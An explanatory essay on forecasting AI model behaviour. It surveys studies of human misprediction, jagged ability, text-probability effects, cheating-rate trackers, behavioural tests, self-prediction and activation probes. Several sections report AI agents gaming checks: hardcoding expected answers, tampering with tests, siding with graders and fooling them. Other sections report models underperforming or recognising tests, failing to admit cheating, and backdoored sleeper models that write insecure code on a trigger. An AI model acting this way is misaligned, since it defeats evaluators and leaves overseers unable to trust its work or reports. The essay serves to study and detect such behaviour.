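Many decisions people hand over to AI, such as how much risk to take with savings, have no right answer, so to predict them a user has to know what the model tends to prefer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make choices in nine economic problems and then predict GPT-4o's average choice when it decided on behalf of a busy user. Participants earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

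| Problem | People's choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by betraying the other. In this game, people's average prediction for GPT-4o was 6 percentage points from what people did themselves and 41 points from what GPT-4o did. The researchers scored this as 6 ÷ (6 + 41), or 0.13, where 0 means the predictions exactly matched human behaviour and 1 means they exactly matched GPT-4o's. The score was between 0.08 and 0.20 on all nine problems.

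People also projected their own preferences onto the model. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give away about 3.5 more. Participants with more experience of AI tools were not noticeably more accurate.

Another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead. They projected themselves about as strongly, but their predictions were much better. For example, they expected 56 per cent of people to cooperate, and 55 per cent did. Using oneself as a model works reasonably well when the other person comes from the same population.

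GPT-4o had to choose immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and newer models may choose differently. The researchers expect people to keep projecting their own preferences even if models come to behave more like a typical person, because people who disagree can't all be right about the same model. They also show mathematically that a modest improvement in a model can leave its users worse off if it persuades them to delegate decisions they should still make themselves.

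### Jagged ability

A model's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at another, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. Researchers call this jagged ability, because a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. One of her examples is a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. When researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total, some models subtracted five. Every model they tested did worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

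Mitchell also explains why a model's exam results can mislead. A bar exam is a reasonable test of a law graduate partly because no graduate has memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet. A good answer from a graduate suggests that they could handle a similar case, but the same answer from a model may mean that the question was in its training data.

Some of Mitchell's examples are now old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably count the kiwis correctly. But as models improve, their weak points can move without becoming easier to find. Abilities are less jagged when we compare models with each other. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single number for each model accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on standard tests. A buyer can therefore predict fairly well which of two models will do better on a new test, but not which questions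 the better model will get wrong.

Professionals have trouble predicting AI behaviour even in their own field. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work. On a business case chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

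A 2025 experiment by METR measured the error more directly. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards thought they had saved 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Doing the work had barely corrected their estimate. The slowdown itself is out of date, because AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

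### Surprised experts and persuasive videos

Specialists have also failed to foresee how models will behave. Before Jan Betley and colleagues published their work on emergent misalignment, they gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's praise for Hitler and its hostility to humans. The survey measured surprise rather than forecast accuracy, but it is a reason to be cautious about explanations that came later, even if they now seem natural.

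What people hear about AI may also affect what they expect from it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a five-minute video that presented language models as either machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the companion video rated the models' cognitive abilities at 5.0 and their emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 4.5 and 1.6 for everyone else. A second experiment nine months later produced the same effect.

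However, the companion video didn't increase trust, and people who saw it trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video. In the second experiment, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the videos helped people predict what a model would do.

Human-like wording alone seems to matter much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people articles that described AI systems in either human or mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on issues such as responsibility for harm and human control, but articles that warned of disaster changed those views substantially. A journalist who writes that a model "thinks" may therefore shape readers' expectations less than one who tells them it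 could be their friend.

### From 0.8 to 62.8 per cent

Understanding one model well may not help predict how another will behave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat by using a loophole instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

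At these rates, we would expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to cheat about 31 times in 50 similar opportunities, and Astra less than once. Both are language models that learned from human text and then had further training, yet no single psychology of "AI" could predict both results. Knowing which company made a model isn't enough either, since Gray Swan recorded a rate of 8.0 per cent for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

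The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench and 4.1 per cent on Gray Swan's test. Grok's rates were much higher, at 78 per cent on CheatBench and 50.9 per cent for version 4.7 on Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers a third set of tests, in cybersecurity, where five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent. These figures are better for identifying which models cheat more than for estimating how often a model will cheat in a particular office.

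### Starting from the pre-training task

Forecasters can start from what a model was pre-trained to do, which is predict text, instead of from human psychology. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues used this idea to predict where models would make mistakes. They reasoned that a model should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

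One test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it letter by letter works equally well whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages that were probable sentences, but only 13 per cent of improbable ones. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

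A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds for the right word are 20 to 100, so the model writes it only about 17 per cent of the time. If the right word were instead 100 times as common as the wrong one, the odds in its favour would be 2,000 to 1.

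Training models to reason before they answer has made their accuracy depend less on how probable the correct answer is, but the effect remains. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable messages and 47 per cent of the least probable. Current models can reason for longer or write a short program to do the decoding, so they probably get nearly all of these simple puzzles right. The probability of the answer may still help to predict how much reasoning a task will take, since o1 wrote more when the answer was improbable.

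The method's main weakness is that it is of little use for predicting what an agent will try to do. Human text contains both honest work and cheating, and the probability of a sentence isn't enough to predict which a coding agent will choose when a test is faulty.

### Asking what reward favours

For that question, it makes more sense to ask which behaviour would have scored best in post-training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that when training rewards a model for passing a check, the model may find a way to pass without doing the job. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describes agents that write the expected answers into a program to pass its tests, or tamper with the tests. Some reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and some do so after being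 told not to. An agent that has often earned reward by passing the check has a habit that competes with such an instruction, so it may disobey where we might expect a conscientious employee to comply.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tested whether reward training makes models side with their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often, as one would predict from the reward.

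In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a theory of which habits spread in this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If 100 come from each of ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward 100 times. If every task has its own environment, that trick can earn reward only once, but "find out what the grader checks" could still earn it 1,000 times. The theory therefore implies that a company that varies its training to make an agent more adaptable could end up with one that focuses more on what the grader checks.

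Several habits may earn the same reward, as with the coding agent and the faulty test, so knowing the reward doesn't tell us which habit training produced. People outside the company also rarely know what the training tasks were or how well the graders caught cheating. The reward gives us good reason to check for cheating, but nobody could have calculated Astra's 0.8 per cent from it.

### Extrapolating from tests

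Behavioural tests can estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way, but rare behaviour takes a great many runs to measure. If a model behaves badly once in every 333 runs, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that 1,000 test runs will show nothing wrong. A model that passes all 1,000 runs could therefore still behave badly about 3,000 times in a million uses.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used small tests to forecast the risk of bad answers across many more prompts. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, even if the chance was far below one in a thousand, rather than counting bad answers. The highest of these probabilities usually rise as more prompts are tested, and the researchers found that they rose in a regular way. They could therefore extend the trend to the much larger number of prompts that a model would receive in use. In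 86 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Tests predict a model's later behaviour only if the later prompts resemble the test prompts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that even modest changes to the prompts can make a forecast inaccurate. They wrote new scenarios from descriptions of existing tests, measured how 12 models behaved in them, and used the results to predict behaviour on the original tests. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on one set of tests about agents acting against their employers.

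Results also go out of date quickly. Forkast, a news site, reports that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before. Within months, another OpenAI model, Astra, had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The tests were different, but a buyer who judged Astra by Sol's record would probably have been too pessimistic.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Forkast describes one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, in which the model tried to work out what the test was for and was completely wrong in about 70 per cent of the samples. That is only partly reassuring, because a model that acts on a wrong guess is still not behaving as it would in ordinary use. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a good result may then mean either that the model is well behaved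 or that it still recognised the test.

### Asking the model, or looking inside it

A much easier method would be to ask the model what it would do. People can often answer that question about themselves, at least roughly. Blandfort and Pawar tried this method with nine sets of behavioural tests, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, breaking company policy and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model how often it would misbehave in various situations and compared its predictions with its measured behaviour.

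| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
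| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself was therefore mostly a description of AI assistants in general. Models also gave estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Larger, more advanced models were not detectably more accurate about themselves. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour made it more accurate about the particular behaviour recorded, but also changed that behaviour, so its description was partly out of date.

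Models' reports of their own past actions are also unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions during its tests. Those that had tried to cheat didn't consistently admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

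Researchers can measure a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models that the company had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. They recorded a model's internal values for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and for the same question followed by "no". They subtracted one set of values from the other to get a direction, as with persona vectors, and then measured how far the model's activity lay along that direction as it read new prompts.

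Before the model had written anything, the measurement could predict whether it would misbehave. For a randomly chosen pair of prompts, one with the trigger and one without, the prompt with the trigger scored higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

However, these models had an artificial fault that switched cleanly on and off, and MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that faults which arise naturally might be harder to detect. The OpenAI team's "toxic persona" feature is more encouraging, because it became more active before any bad behaviour showed up in tests. In both cases, the researchers had examples of both good and bad behaviour to compare. A detector for one kind of bad behaviour may miss another, and few people outside the companies can examine the internals of the leading models.

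### Where human psychology still competes

These methods answer different questions, so the best starting point depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Which tasks will be unexpectedly hard for it? | How common the task and its answer are in ordinary text |
| Might it exploit a check that is easy to fool? | What earned reward in training |
| How often will it cheat in this job? | Tests of the same model on the same kind of work |
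| Which of several situations is riskiest? | How other models behaved in them |
| Is it about to do something unusual? | Its internal activity |
| What will it do in an ordinary conversation? | Human psychology and experience of similar assistants |

People can use human psychology to predict AI behaviour without any equipment, and some of it may work better as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies something like Dennett's intentional stance to models, by inferring a model's belief from some of its answers and using it to predict an action in a new case. Weaker models were more likely to act as the inferred belief grew stronger, but the relationship was noisy. The strongest models came closer to acting whenever the belief passed a certain level, which makes them easier to predict this way.

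This is evidence for treating capable models as rational agents, which is a weaker assumption than treating them as human. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to belong with them. Only two of 11 people said yes, probably because 41 isn't in the teens or thirties. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all 30 runs, because all the numbers are odd. The researchers picked this case because the disagreement was so large, and 11 people is a small sample. But the models' reasoning is easy to follow, and someone could have predicted their answer by expecting them to apply the simplest rule, though probably not by consulting their own intuition.

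People can also keep imagining a character but change which one. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants seem to have asked what they would do themselves. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest asking instead what AI assistants usually do in that situation. Other models' behaviour was a good predictor of when a model would exploit a loophole in its grading (correlation 0.89), but it did not help predict when a model would break company policy in one set of customer-service tasks (−0.09). A company that plans to let an agent handle refunds would therefore need to test that agent on refunds.
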